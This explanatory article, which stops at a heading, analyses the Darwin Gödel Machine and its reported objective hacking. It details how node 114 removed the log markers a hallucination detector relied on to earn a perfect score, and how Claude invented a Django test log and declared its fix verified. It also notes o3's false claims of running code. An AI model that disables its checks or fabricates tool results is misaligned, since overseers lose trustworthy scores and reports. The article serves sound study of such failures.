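# Objective hacking in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself

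## How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites and tests its agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a research system in which AI programs that write code also rewrite themselves. The system scores each new version on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Tokyo company Sakana AI built the DGM. In one experiment, they used it to try to fix a fault in its agents, which sometimes made up the results of software tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score after only two rewrites, but it still had the fault. Against instructions, it had removed from its own code the markers that the scoring relied on. The researchers reported this and called it objective hacking.

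Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe both the system and the hack in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They posted the paper as a preprint on 29 May 2025 and revised it on 12 March 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, lists the paper in its 2026 programme. The preprint and the revision describe the hack in nearly the same words. Sakana AI's website post, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, is a shorter version for general readers.

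### The starting agent

A coding agent is a program that directs a language model through a coding task. It consists of prompts, tools and a workflow, which is the order of steps. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same throughout a run, so any improvement the DGM finds has to come from the program around the model.

A language model by itself only produces text, so a surrounding program has to run commands for it. The model writes a request in a set format. The program recognises the request, runs the tool, and adds the output to the text the model reads before its next step.

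Each run begins with a single agent, node 0. It has a command line without internet access and a file editor that can only show, create or overwrite whole files. The prompt gives the agent the location of a code repository, a description of the problem to solve and directions for running the repository's tests. The model then chooses which tool to use at each step. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Node 0 solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best agent after 80 iterations solved 50%.

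### One iteration

The DGM keeps its agents in an archive, which initially holds only node 0. The system starts each iteration by picking a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes a change. Zhang and colleagues write in their main text that each parent analyses its own logs and proposes the next feature, but their appendix specifies that o1 does this, because they found that it reasoned better than the other models available at the time. For SWE-bench, o1 receives the agent's code, the log of a failed attempt at a task, the task itself, the agent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. The prompt asks for one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not tied to any particular repository, written as a GitHub issue, the kind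 of ticket that programmers file to request a feature.

The parent gets this ticket as an ordinary coding task, except that the repository it must change is its own source code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet powers the agent during this step. The agent's changes to its own code therefore involve two models, with o1 writing the request and Claude, running inside the parent's program, carrying it out.

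The changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent were mostly simple. The first made the agent check its work before submitting it and try again if it had changed only test files. Another gave the file editor an option to show a range of lines. The next, which produced node 24, replaced whole-file overwriting with a command that swaps one exact piece of text for another and fails if the original text occurs more than once.

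The DGM first tests the edited copy, a new agent called the child, on ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. If the child passes, the DGM tests it on a larger batch. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't score higher than its parent. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children met these requirements, and the DGM discarded the rest.

The system saves each self-modification as a code change, so anyone with the archive can trace a node's lineage, the chain of edits from node 0 to that node. Sakana AI describes this as a "transparent, traceable lineage of every change", and both the company and the paper list it among the system's safeguards, along with sandboxed execution and time limits. While the loop runs, however, changes are scored only by the benchmark, and no person approves them before they enter the archive.

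### How a score turns into descendants

Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep weak agents because a mediocre design can lead to a good one. They borrow this idea from research on open-endedness, the study of search processes that go on producing new things. The lineage of their best SWE-bench agent slightly supports it, since two agents in that lineage scored worse than their own parents. A version of the system that always picks the highest scorer as parent reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, against 50.0% for the full system, and 30.0% on Polyglot, against 38.0%. The Polyglot gap is stronger evidence because three repeat runs of the full system there had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, whereas the paper presents a single SWE-bench run, which costs about $22,000 and takes two weeks.

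The lottery itself works as follows. Each agent in the archive has a score α between 0 and 1 and a number n of working children, that is, children that can still edit code. From these the DGM computes two quantities:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(α − α₀))), with λ = 10 and α₀ = 0.5

h = 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor, s, is an S-shaped function of the agent's score that rises most steeply around 50%; λ sets its steepness and α₀ its midpoint. The second, h, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, cuts an agent's weight to a half after one working child and to a third after two, so that the search does not keep returning to the same agent. An agent's weight is w = s × h, and its chance of selection in a draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score are excluded from the draw.

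In a hypothetical archive of three agents, node 0 scored 0.20 and has two working children, nodes 1 and 2. The children are equally good and should both score 0.40, but node 2 has found a way to score 0.60 without being any better.

| Agent | Score α | Working children n | s | h | Weight w | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 0 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.047 | 1/3 | 0.016 | 2% |
| Node 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 26% |
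| Node 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.731 | 72% |

With an accurate score of 0.40, node 2 would have had the same chance as node 1 of becoming a parent, about 49%. Its inflated score, twenty points higher, makes it nearly three times as likely as node 1 to be chosen.

The effect then compounds. On SWE-bench the DGM draws two parents at a time and can draw the same agent twice. The chance that both draws fall on node 2 is slightly better than even. If they do, and both new agents work, those agents inherit the trick and also score 0.60, unless an edit happens to touch it. The novelty bonus then cuts node 2's own weight to a third, as intended. But its two children start at full weight, so the three agents together have about an 86% chance of being picked on the next draw, while node 1, which is just as good, is down to about 14%.

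The formula does not consider how an agent got its score. The only limit is that agents with perfect scores cannot become parents. Node 114, the agent that removed the markers, scored the maximum of 2.0. Zhang and colleagues say that they kept the settings of the main experiments apart from the scoring and the number of tasks. If so, node 114 could never have become a parent. The limit would not have stopped a trick that earned a high but imperfect score from spreading.

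Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, also criticize this kind of selection for a reason unrelated to cheating. They point out that a high-scoring agent may have unproductive descendants, so even an honestly earned benchmark score can be a poor guide to which agent should reproduce. Zhang and colleagues base their design on the opposite expectation, which they call a key assumption. They reason that editing one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself.

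### What an agent can change

An agent can change anything in its own Python code, including its prompts, tools, workflow, and the way it records what it has done. It cannot change how the archive is maintained or how parents are chosen. Zhang and colleagues kept these processes fixed, partly to save computing costs, and left changing them to future work. Their public code repository keeps the starting agent in coding_agent.py and the program that runs the loop in a separate file, DGM_outer.py.

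The paper is less clear about whether agents could edit the scoring code. Its safety section limits self-modification to the agent's own codebase, but its ethics statement also includes "evaluation harnesses", the code that runs the tests. Read literally, the ethics statement would let agents edit the scoring code, though the wording may just be loose. For the experiment on made-up tool use, Zhang and colleagues report that they hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. But the code that wrote the markers was in coding_agent.py, so the evidence for the score came from a file that every agent could rewrite.

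### Tests in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes the first part of its name from Darwin, for its selection among variants, and the rest from a much older proposal. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a self-improving program that would rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite was useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known of its environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It then searches for a rewrite together with a proof that switching to it now yields higher utility than leaving the code unchanged. Leaving the code unchanged includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources. The design is named after the logician Kurt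 Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it. His incompleteness theorem also limits the machine, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and the machine has to pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove.

Zhang and colleagues drop the requirement for a proof because, they argue, nobody can show in advance that a given change will help an agent built on a language model. For example, a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse the model in another. So the DGM makes the change and measures its effect on a benchmark.

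Testing changes instead of proving that they help makes self-improvement practical, but it also makes the hack possible. A test result is evidence about a change only if the test still measures what it measured before, and here the change can alter the conditions of the test. Requiring proof would only partly solve this problem. Schmidhuber's machine proves gains in the utility function its designers wrote, so if that function rewards the wrong thing, a valid proof will still lead to an unwanted result.

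### Objective hacking

Zhang and colleagues define objective hacking as "optimizing for the measurable objective instead of truly solving the underlying problem". They later describe it as a system serving a predefined, quantifiable objective but failing the spirit of the task. They liken it to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system that learns by trial and error from a reward signal sometimes finds ways to collect the reward without doing the task. Under either definition, the optimizer can be the DGM as a whole, which favours high scorers by design, and need not be a single agent with its own aim.

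The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also connects the episode to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The phrasing comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities, where the people being measured could see the measure and adapt to it. In the DGM the measure is literally a target, because the benchmark score α goes straight into the formula used to choose which agents reproduce.

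Sakana AI's post uses the older language of reward hacking and applies it more broadly than the paper applies "objective hacking". The post's first example of the DGM having "hacked its reward function" is an agent that faked a log of unit tests it had never run. The paper treats those fake logs as hallucination, which the experiment was meant to fix, and uses "objective hacking" only for what node 114 did to the score.

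## The test results the agent made up

Zhang and colleagues attribute the fake test logs to hallucination of tool use. An agent would write that it had run a repository's tests when it had not, list the results and conclude that its code change worked. The researchers saw this when the input to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) had become very long because it included every earlier tool call and its output.

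Claude normally requests a tool in a structured form, separate from its ordinary text, and then waits for the output. In the faulty case, Claude wrote the request, a made-up output and its reaction to that output as ordinary text in a single reply. The program found no structured request, so it ran nothing. It probably raised no error either, since replies without tool calls are normal.

### The Django log

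The example in the paper's appendix involves Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's dbshell command opens a database's own command-line program, such as psql for PostgreSQL. Claude first cited the test instructions in its prompt and gave a command for running dbshell's PostgreSQL tests. It then wrote that it had used the command line, and gave the input and output.

The invented output opens with lines that Django's test program normally prints, such as Django's install location and a system check that found no issues. Six tests follow, each marked "ok". They cover accented letters in usernames and passwords, a basic connection, colons, backslashes, a login without a password, and a user interrupting psql from the keyboard. The log ends with a total time of 0.001 seconds and the word "OK".

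Claude then went one by one through the six test results it had just written, counted six passes and no failures, and drew five conclusions about its code. It said the tests' speed was to be expected because they only imitate the call to psql, as Django's real tests do. Finally, it declared the problem "successfully fixed and verified through the test suite".

The invented log's description of the sixth test misspells "queries" as "quries", a mistake that also appears in Django's own test file. Claude had either read that file earlier in the session or learned its text in training.

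Zhang and colleagues do not say which agent wrote the log or which task it was working on. The task was probably django-10973, the first on their list of ten tasks that every new agent must attempt. The number in a SWE-bench task's name is that of the code change that resolved the original issue. Bowring (2019), in *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, linked change 10973 to a request to alter how dbshell passes the password to psql. The new method uses an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. This is consistent with one of Claude's five conclusions, that its code handled environment variables properly.

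If this was the task, the real tests might well have failed. Django's older tests for this feature expected the password in a file and used a stand-in for a Python function that Django would no longer call after the requested change. Making that change without updating the tests would have broken them. If the agent had also rewritten the tests, they might have passed. The invented log can't show which would have happened, because no code ran to produce it.

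### Why a model can write such a log

Zhang and colleagues report that invented calls tend to appear in long contexts, but do not test why. The explanation here is an inference from how language models work and from details of the example.

A language model produces text in small pieces, choosing each one according to how likely it is to follow everything before it. Late in a session, an agent's context may hold dozens of commands, each followed by its output. A sentence announcing a test run is then likely to be followed by another log in the same format, and a heading for the result is likely to be followed by a result. The DGM's starting agent would have filled its context quickly because its editor could only show and overwrite whole files.

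The format of the invented log supports this explanation. Its four labels, for the tool, the input, the result and the model's response, match the four entries that the agent's code records for a real call, in the same order. So Claude had probably seen earlier calls written out as labelled text. If so, its context contained many examples of tool use that looked like ordinary writing, and it produced another one.

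The word "Error:" also appears directly above the six passing tests. Python's standard test program sends its results to the channel meant for error messages, so a tool that labels everything from that channel "Error:" would print the word above passing results too. Claude had probably seen this in real outputs and copied it.

Randomness also plays a part. Zhang and colleagues ran all their models at a temperature of 1.0, so the models drew each piece of text at random according to its estimated probability. A model could therefore begin an invented call even when that was not the most likely continuation. Once it had drawn the first few words, the rest of the call became likely.

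The same reasoning may explain why the made-up results showed all six tests passing. Records of programming work often end with passing tests, and by this stage Claude's context was mostly about producing a fix.

A model may also give too little weight to its tool-calling instructions when the context is very long, and Anthropic's training may have rewarded Claude for reporting success. Researchers could test whether Claude was imitating the labelled logs by removing them while keeping the context equally long. If invented calls then became rare, imitation would be the main cause. If they stayed as common, context length or training would be a better explanation.

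### What the invented result did next

According to Sakana AI, the invented log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later wrongly concluded that its code changes had passed all the unit tests. The appendix leaves out this consequence.

This can happen because a model's only record of a session is the text in its context. Real and invented outputs may differ in format, but their content looks the same. When an agent is deciding whether to revise its change or submit it, a list of six passes is a good reason to submit. The invented log is therefore worse than a skipped test, because an agent with passing results in its context has no apparent need to run the tests later.

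The error could also affect the next round of self-modification, because o1 bases its proposals on the logs of failed attempts and is prompted to note which tools the agent used and how. o1 would have the private test results, which would show that the attempt had failed even if the agent reported success. But o1 might still conclude that the agent had run its own tests, and could then propose better tests when the real problem was that the agent had run none.

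One design in the paper largely avoids this problem. In the lineage of the best agent on Polyglot, the agent's own Python code runs the test command, checks whether it finished without an error, and summarises the results for the model. The model could still describe the results wrongly, but it could not replace them with invented ones. On SWE-bench, node 0 relied on Claude to request each test run, so Claude could write a fake one instead.

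### Hallucination or reward hacking

The paper calls the invented log a hallucination, while Sakana AI calls it reward hacking. Hallucination implies a fault in Claude, a model that the DGM uses but cannot change, whereas reward hacking implies that the fault comes from the process that selects agents by their scores.

The evidence fits the appendix better. Behaviour is reward hacking only if it increases a reward. On SWE-bench, the DGM scores an agent by running the benchmark's own tests on the code it submits, so falsely reporting that tests passed doesn't directly raise the score. In the later experiment on made-up tool use, an invented call was supposed to lower the score.

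Sakana AI could defend its wording by pointing to Claude's training. If Anthropic's rewards favoured confident reports of success, the invented log could be a result of reward hacking from before the DGM existed. But neither the company nor the paper makes this argument or offers evidence for it.

Sakana AI's wording is also inconsistent. The company writes that the agent "faked a log", and immediately afterwards that it "mistakenly thought" its changes had passed. An agent that deliberately faked a log would not normally treat it as real evidence. The second description fits a model that wrote a plausible log and later could not tell it from a real one.

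Claude may still have chosen to fake the log without leaving a trace of that choice in its context. Sakana AI leans this way in its caption to the example, writing that the model "seems to know it should run the unit tests". The log shows that Claude had the instruction to run them, because it quoted the command. But the log contains no sentence in which Claude considers whether to run the tests or decides against it. Claude could also have known that it should run the tests without knowing that it hadn't.

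### Whether the behaviour evolved

The DGM never changes Claude's weights, so editing an agent's program could not have trained the model to invent logs. Zhang and colleagues describe the behaviour as a tendency of Claude in long contexts, which suggests that Claude had it before the DGM ran.

The edits could still have made invented tool calls more or less common by changing what Claude had to read. Some of the DGM's improvements shorten the context, such as the option to view a range of lines instead of a whole file. Others are likely to lengthen it, because some later agents make several attempts at a task, and some consider their earlier attempts when they try again. Such an agent could solve more tasks and also invent more tool calls.

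Zhang and colleagues don't report how often node 0 or its descendants did this in the main experiments. The cases could be counted, though, because their code repository includes the starting agent's SWE-bench logs and links to all the model outputs from the experiments in the paper. An invented call in node 0's logs would confirm that the behaviour came before any self-modification. If such calls became more frequent along a lineage, the edits would be partly responsible.

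### Newer models

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 also often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. The DGM's agents did have a working command line, so they could have obtained the results they invented by running one command.

Some of o3's false claims are hard to explain as attempts to please anyone. One user reported that o3 claimed to have needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds, which most users would prefer. A person given the same job could have made the claim truthfully, so the model may have been writing what a human worker would write. Claude's comments on the Django tests are similar, since a programmer who had run them might have written much the same summary. But unlike the weekend claim, a false report of passing tests makes the work look better than it is.

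AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers a wider range of models. It draws on the AI Village, a public project in which AI agents use computers to pursue open-ended goals. AI Digest had run 16 models there and found that false claims were common. It did not see any agent state in its reasoning that it intended to lie. AI Digest notes that models have stated such an intention in other experiments, but rarely. More often they make self-serving false statements that people would object to from a human, whether or not the human meant to deceive.

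Neither Transluce nor AI Digest gives a rate of invented tool results for 2026 models. Transluce's report is from 2025, and AI Digest looked at many kinds of false statements. AI Digest also warns that lies are inherently hard to detect. Invented tool results should be easier to find, because a developer can compare the calls an agent reports with the calls its program actually ran, without needing to know what the model intended. This comparison works only if the program's record is accurate.

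## The experiment against made-up tool use, and the agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues tried to use the DGM itself to eliminate the invented tool calls. In a separate run, the DGM scored its agents on whether they avoided inventing tool calls. The agents still worked on SWE-bench tasks, but solving them no longer counted toward their scores.

### The set-up of the run

The run lasted 150 iterations, compared with 80 in the main experiments. At one new agent per iteration, it produced about 150 agents besides node 0. The researchers say they kept the other settings of the main experiments, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) presumably both edited the agents' code and was the model the agents ran on during testing.

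Every agent in this run attempted three tasks, while in the main run a working agent attempted 60 and the strongest attempted 200. Zhang and colleagues reason that three tasks are enough for a reliable signal because an agent that invents a tool call in one task is likely to do so in others.

This works well for agents that invent tool calls nearly all the time. For the rest, how well it works depends on how similar the tasks are. Suppose an agent invents a call in half of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. Its chance of completing three tasks without an invented call is 0.5³, or one in eight. An agent that invents a call in a tenth of its tasks has a 73% chance (0.9³). Among 150 agents, several would probably get a clean result by luck.

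The researchers could reply that the tasks are not independent. Claude tends to invent tool calls in long contexts, and the length of the context depends partly on the agent's program, which is the same in every task. That is plausible, but they give no figures on how often one agent's tasks had the same outcome.

Testing on so few tasks also made the run cheap. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350. At that rate, testing 150 agents on three tasks each would cost about $2,600, not counting the editing steps, compared with $22,000 for the main run.

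The DGM paper does not explain how the new score, which runs from 0 to 2, went into the formula for choosing parents, which was designed for scores between 0 and 1. If the researchers had used the raw score, every agent with 1 or more would have counted as perfect and been excluded as a parent, so the search could never have built on its best agents. They more likely divided the score by two. In that case, an agent with a score of 1.0 would have had about 75 times the weight of an agent with 0 and the same number of children, and an agent with 1.67 would have had about 144 times the weight. The DGM would then have strongly favoured any agent that seemed to have stopped inventing tool calls.

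### What the agents could see

The researchers report that agents hacked more often when they could see the checking functions, the code that reads the logs and computes the score. In this run, the researchers hid that code and told the agents not to change the markers. They do not quote this instruction, so it is unclear whether it explained what the markers were for.

The agents' own code still contained the lines that wrote the markers. If o1 and Claude both worked from that code, as in the main SWE-bench experiments, they could see that the program wrote markers into its log, but not which function read them or how it counted them. The DGM also had no check to reject edits that broke the instruction not to touch the markers.

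The starting agent in this run seems to have had a different layout from the one in the main experiments, where coding_agent.py imports the code that talks to the model from a separate file, llm_withtools. The code change that Zhang and colleagues print for node 114 alters a function called chat_with_claude inside coding_agent.py itself. Node 114's parent was one edit away from node 0, so that edit could have moved the function there, but the researchers more likely started this run from a different version of the agent. When they write that all other settings stayed the same, they probably mean the search settings and not every line of the starting code.

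### How the markers expose an invented call

The detector exploits Claude's habit, seen in the Django example, of imitating real logs when it invents a call. The researchers put markers into the real logs that would show up in any copy. The detector works as follows:

1. Claude requests a tool in the proper structured form, and the agent's program runs it.
2. The program records the call in its log under special markers. One marker labels the name of the tool, another its input and another its result. A fourth labels what Claude replies after reading the result.
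3. The recorded call becomes part of the text that Claude reads later in the session.
4. When Claude invents a call, it writes out an imitation of these records as ordinary text and copies the markers along with the rest.
5. The checking functions search Claude's ordinary text for markers. If they find one, they count it as an invented call.

The program writes markers only into its own log entries, so a marker inside Claude's text must have come from Claude. Some mapmakers have used the same trick. They drew a street that did not exist, and if it later appeared on a competitor's map, they knew the competitor had copied theirs.

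Zhang and colleagues describe the marking and the searching, but not the step in which Claude reads the markers. The detector can't work without that step, because Claude has no other way to learn what the markers look like while fixing a bug in Django. The labels in the Django log also suggest that Claude had read the records of earlier calls.

A marker in Claude's text is strong evidence that Claude made up a tool call. A rare exception could be Claude quoting its own log for a legitimate reason, such as commenting on an earlier command.

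The absence of markers is much weaker evidence. Claude could write that it had run the tests and that they had all passed, without imitating the log. That claim would be as false as the Django log and would affect Claude's later decisions in the same way, but it would contain no markers. The detector would also miss an imitation that left the markers out. It also finds nothing if the real log has no markers to copy, and node 114 created this situation for its own detector by removing them.

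### The hallucination score

Each task was worth up to two points. An agent earned up to one point if Claude's text in the log showed no invented tool calls. It could earn up to one more only if the log met that condition and, as Zhang and colleagues put it, "tools were used in all Claude calls". An agent's score was the average over its three tasks.

The rules leave open whether an agent could earn part of a point. If each point was all or nothing, a task could end in one of three ways:

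| What the checks found in a task | Hallucination point | Tool-use point | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented call | 0 | not counted | 0 |
| No invented call, but at least one Claude call without a tool | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No invented call, and a tool in every Claude call | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total over three tasks is then a whole number from 0 to 6, so the average can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1.33, 1.67 or 2. Node 96 got 5 of the 6 points, for an average of 1.67, the highest possible score below the maximum. Node 114 got all 6 points, for an average of 2.0.

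Zhang and colleagues do not break either score down by task, but most of the breakdown can be worked out. A score of 2.0 requires both points on all three tasks. Node 96 earned 5 points in total, and any two tasks can contribute at most 4, so each task must have earned at least 1. A task reaches 1 only when the checks find no invented call, so the detector found none in any of node 96's three tasks, and the missing point was a tool-use point. If the points were all or nothing, two tasks earned 2 and one earned 1. If the researchers gave partial credit, the loss could be spread over several tasks, with each task scoring 1.67, for example, but it would still be a loss of tool-use credit.

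The tool-use point probably exists because an agent could earn the hallucination point without doing anything useful. An agent that never used a tool would produce no real log for Claude to imitate and would pass the check for invented calls. The extra point rewards the agent for also doing the work, but it cannot prevent pointless tool use, since a command that only prints the name of the current folder counts as a tool call.

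The phrase "all Claude calls" is ambiguous, but it more likely refers to each conversation the agent's program starts with Claude than to each reply. The check would then test whether Claude used at least one real tool in each conversation. If every reply had to contain a tool request, almost no session could earn the full point, because a session usually ends when Claude answers without requesting a tool.

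Neither point depends on whether the agent fixed the bug. An agent could fail all three SWE-bench tasks and still score 2.0, as long as Claude ran real commands and made none up. This is reasonable for an experiment about one fault, but node 96's score of 1.67 doesn't measure how well that agent writes code.

### Node 96: better logs, then a filter

Zhang and colleagues call node 96 one of two promising solutions in the run and report that it scored 1.67 without objective hacking. They summarise the edits that led to it but don't include any of the code.

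The early edits in node 96's lineage improved how the agent recorded its tool calls, so that its program could better recognise when Claude had made one up. The agents could not see the researchers' checking functions, so they were building their own detector. The program is well placed to spot made-up calls because it runs every real one itself.

Later edits tried several ways of handling invented tool calls. In one example the researchers give, the program removed an invented call from Claude's output when it determined that no tool had run. This edit may not reduce how often Claude invents calls.

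The filter repairs the agent only if it removes an invented test log before the log enters Claude's context. Claude then has no false result to rely on and may still run the tests, so the agent as a whole has less of the problem even if Claude has not changed. If the filter only cleans up the recorded output, the invented log stays in Claude's context and the filter does nothing useful.

The detector searches Claude's text for markers, so a filter that deletes an invented passage deletes its markers too. Node 96's clean result on all three tasks could mean that Claude stopped inventing tool calls, or that the program removed the inventions before the checking functions ran. The researchers write only that node 96 addressed hallucination "to some extent", which would fit the second possibility.

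A filter might also explain the lost tool-use point. If Claude answered a message with only an invented test run and the filter removed it, the log would contain no tool runs and no markers in Claude's text. The agent would then keep its hallucination point but miss the tool-use point. A plain answer from Claude with no invented call would have scored the same, so we can't confirm this explanation from the score.

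Node 96 and node 114 may therefore have satisfied the detector in a similar way, by making sure that Claude's text contained no markers. Unlike node 114's program, node 96's looked for invented calls and removed them, which can help the agent even when no one is scoring it.

### Node 114: the markers go

Node 114 scored 2.0 after two modifications to the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues write that it got there "quickly", which refers to the length of its lineage. If the DGM numbered its agents in the order it made them, node 114 came after node 96, about three quarters of the way through the run. A late agent may still be only two edits away from the starting agent because the DGM can branch from any eligible agent at any time.

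The researchers print the second of the two modifications. It removes seven lines from coding_agent.py and adds sixteen, all in the part of chat_with_claude that handles tool calls. In that part of the code, Claude requests a tool, then the program runs it, records the call, sends the result back to Claude, and records Claude's reply. The edit changes only the two recording steps.

The agent did not change the line that runs the tool. Above that line, it edited a comment, a note to human readers that Python ignores. The old comment described the step as processing the tool call, and the new one adds that the program will "record in structured format".

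Below that line, the old code added three entries to output_ls, the list that holds the agent's record of the session. They contained the tool's name, input and result, each labeled with its own marker. The agent replaced all three with a single entry called "tool_invocation", which contains the same information under the ordinary names "name", "input" and "result". A new comment above it reads "Use structured format instead of text markers".

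The agent did not change the next lines, which send the tool's result back to Claude. The old code then recorded the text of Claude's reply under the fourth marker, and the agent deleted that line too. The new code records the reply under the ordinary names "tool_response" and "content", and only if the reply contains text. The old code would have made an entry even if the reply contained only another tool request.

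| Recorded item | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | Marker for tool use | "name", inside "tool_invocation" |
| What Claude sent to the tool | Marker for tool input | "input", inside "tool_invocation" |
| What the tool returned | Marker for tool result | "result", inside "tool_invocation" |
| Claude's reply to the result | Marker for Claude's response | "content", inside "tool_response" |

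A programmer who knew nothing about the detector might well approve this change. The new log keeps everything in the old one except empty replies, and it puts the three parts of a tool call in one record. The printed lines remove the code that used the markers but leave the markers' definitions unchanged. The tidier format does not show whether the agent meant to defeat the detector.

The edit did defeat the check. Before the change, each real tool call put markers into the log, and an invented call that imitated the log would carry them into Claude's text. Afterwards the real records contained only ordinary words such as "name" and "result". If Claude still made up tool calls, it would probably have imitated the new format, which had no markers to copy. The checking functions would then have found no markers in Claude's text and awarded the hallucination point for every task.

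Node 114 would have earned its three hallucination points whether Claude invented a tool call in every task or in none, so the points are not evidence that the edit stopped the hallucinations. The edit also gives no reason to expect this, since it doesn't shorten Claude's context, change Claude's instructions or compare what Claude writes with the tools that ran.

Zhang and colleagues also write that node 114 did not solve the underlying problem. This is very likely correct, but they don't print an invented call attributed to node 114 or count how many there were. The published code shows that the detector could no longer work, but the claim that Claude kept inventing calls inside node 114 rests on the researchers' statement.

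One way to check that claim would be to search Claude's text in the node 114 logs for the new labels, since a model that imitates the log would now copy those labels. Another would be to restore the four markers to node 114, leave the rest of its code unchanged, and rerun it on the same tasks. This second test would need more than three attempts because Claude's output varies from run to run.

Sakana AI writes that the DGM removed the markers "in some cases" and that in many others it found solutions that addressed the fault. The paper describes one agent that removed the markers and one that did not. It does not report how many agents did either, so the share of agents in the run that cheated is unknown.

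### How node 114 earned the tool-use points

The missing markers explain only half of node 114's score of 2.0. With three hallucination points and no tool-use points, its average over the three tasks would have been 1.0. So the checking functions also counted Claude as having used tools in every call on all three tasks, even though node 114's program no longer wrote the markers that recorded real tool use.

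Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they measured tool use for this point. They describe using the markers only to search for invented calls. The score rules out the simplest method, counting the markers that the program writes when a tool really runs, because node 114's program had stopped writing them and the count would have been zero.

The checking functions may have used a different record. If the researchers counted Claude's structured tool requests, editing the log would have made no difference. Node 114's tool-use points on these tasks would then be legitimate, and only its hallucination points would be worthless.

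The check may instead have passed by default. A function that searches the marked tool calls for problems will find none if there are no marked calls. Programmers can easily make this mistake. For example, Python's built-in function for testing whether every item in a list meets a condition returns "true" when the list is empty. If the checking functions used such a test, removing the markers would have earned node 114 both points for every task, and its whole score would be an artefact of the edit.

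The check might also have recognised tool calls by a feature that survived the edit, such as the name of the command-line tool, which still appears in the new record. In that case the tool-use points would again reflect real activity, but only by luck, because the researchers could not have predicted what format an agent would invent.

How much the hack achieved depends on which explanation is right. The edit disabled one of two checks if the researchers had a separate record of tool use, and both if the check for tool use passed by default. Node 114 received the maximum score either way. A separate record would need no repair, but a check that passes on an empty list should be changed to give points only when it finds evidence that a tool ran.

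The README in Zhang and colleagues' public code repository lists evaluation code for SWE-bench and Polyglot but no separate part for this experiment. If node 114's sessions are among the published model logs, a reader could count the real tool requests in each session to check whether the agent deserved its tool-use points. To see why it received those points, the reader would need the checking functions.

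## How the authors, the press and critics read the episode

Hardly anyone disputes that node 114's edit left the detector with nothing to find, but people disagree about what kind of event it was. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a case of a measure failing once the system optimised for it. Sakana AI's website post and several news and forum writers describe an agent that cheated. Others blame the researchers for basing a score on records that the agent could rewrite, and some see a warning about self-improving software. A few writers hold two of these views at once.

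Apart from the paper and the company's post, the commentary consists mainly of short news reports, blog posts and forum comments, and many commenters were reacting to someone else's summary. Detailed comment from AI safety researchers outside the project is hard to find.

### The authors: a measure that became a target

Zhang and colleagues describe the hack in an appendix, as part of a case study on hallucination. They conclude that the DGM can pursue goals other than better coding, and they read node 114 as a case of Goodhart's law. They also say it supports earlier open-endedness research, which argued that optimising quantitative measures often produces undesirable or pathological results.

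On this view, node 114 needs no special explanation, because a search that rewards a high score will find whatever raises it, and disabling the detector raises the score as surely as fixing the fault. Zhang and colleagues were already wary of optimizing a single score, which is partly why the DGM keeps weak agents in its archive. In their conclusion they suggest also evolving the set of tasks along with the agents, so that self-improvement no longer depends on one fixed objective. The hack is consistent with their general argument, even though it spoiled their score.

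Sakana AI adds that the researchers caught the hack quickly because the DGM saves every change. This argument is strongest in comparison with ordinary model training, where a learned way to evade a detector would lie somewhere in billions of numbers that nobody can read. Node 114's change is 23 lines of Python, and a programmer can soon see which lines are gone. But Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to understand or control.

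The researchers also use the experiment as evidence that self-modification could make AI systems safer. In the main text they argue that the DGM could find better internal safeguards or make itself more transparent, provided its score rewarded those qualities. Sakana AI calls the results on reducing made-up tool use encouraging, and node 96 is the paper's example of an honest improvement. But the condition about the score is hard to meet. In this run the score was meant to reward the quality the researchers wanted, and the only agent they report with a perfect score did not have it.

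In the main text, Zhang and colleagues present this experiment only as a preliminary investigation into countermeasures for hallucination. They write in the same section that they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, which is consistent with seeing the hack as a measurement failure rather than malice. But they do not discuss node 114 there, so a reader who skips the appendix will not learn that the hack happened.

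Peer review seems to have changed this account little, since the wording barely differs between the preprint and the revision. ICLR accepted the paper as a poster, but that decision covered the whole paper and does not show whether the reviewers agreed with the authors about node 114 or gave it much thought.

### The agent as a cheat

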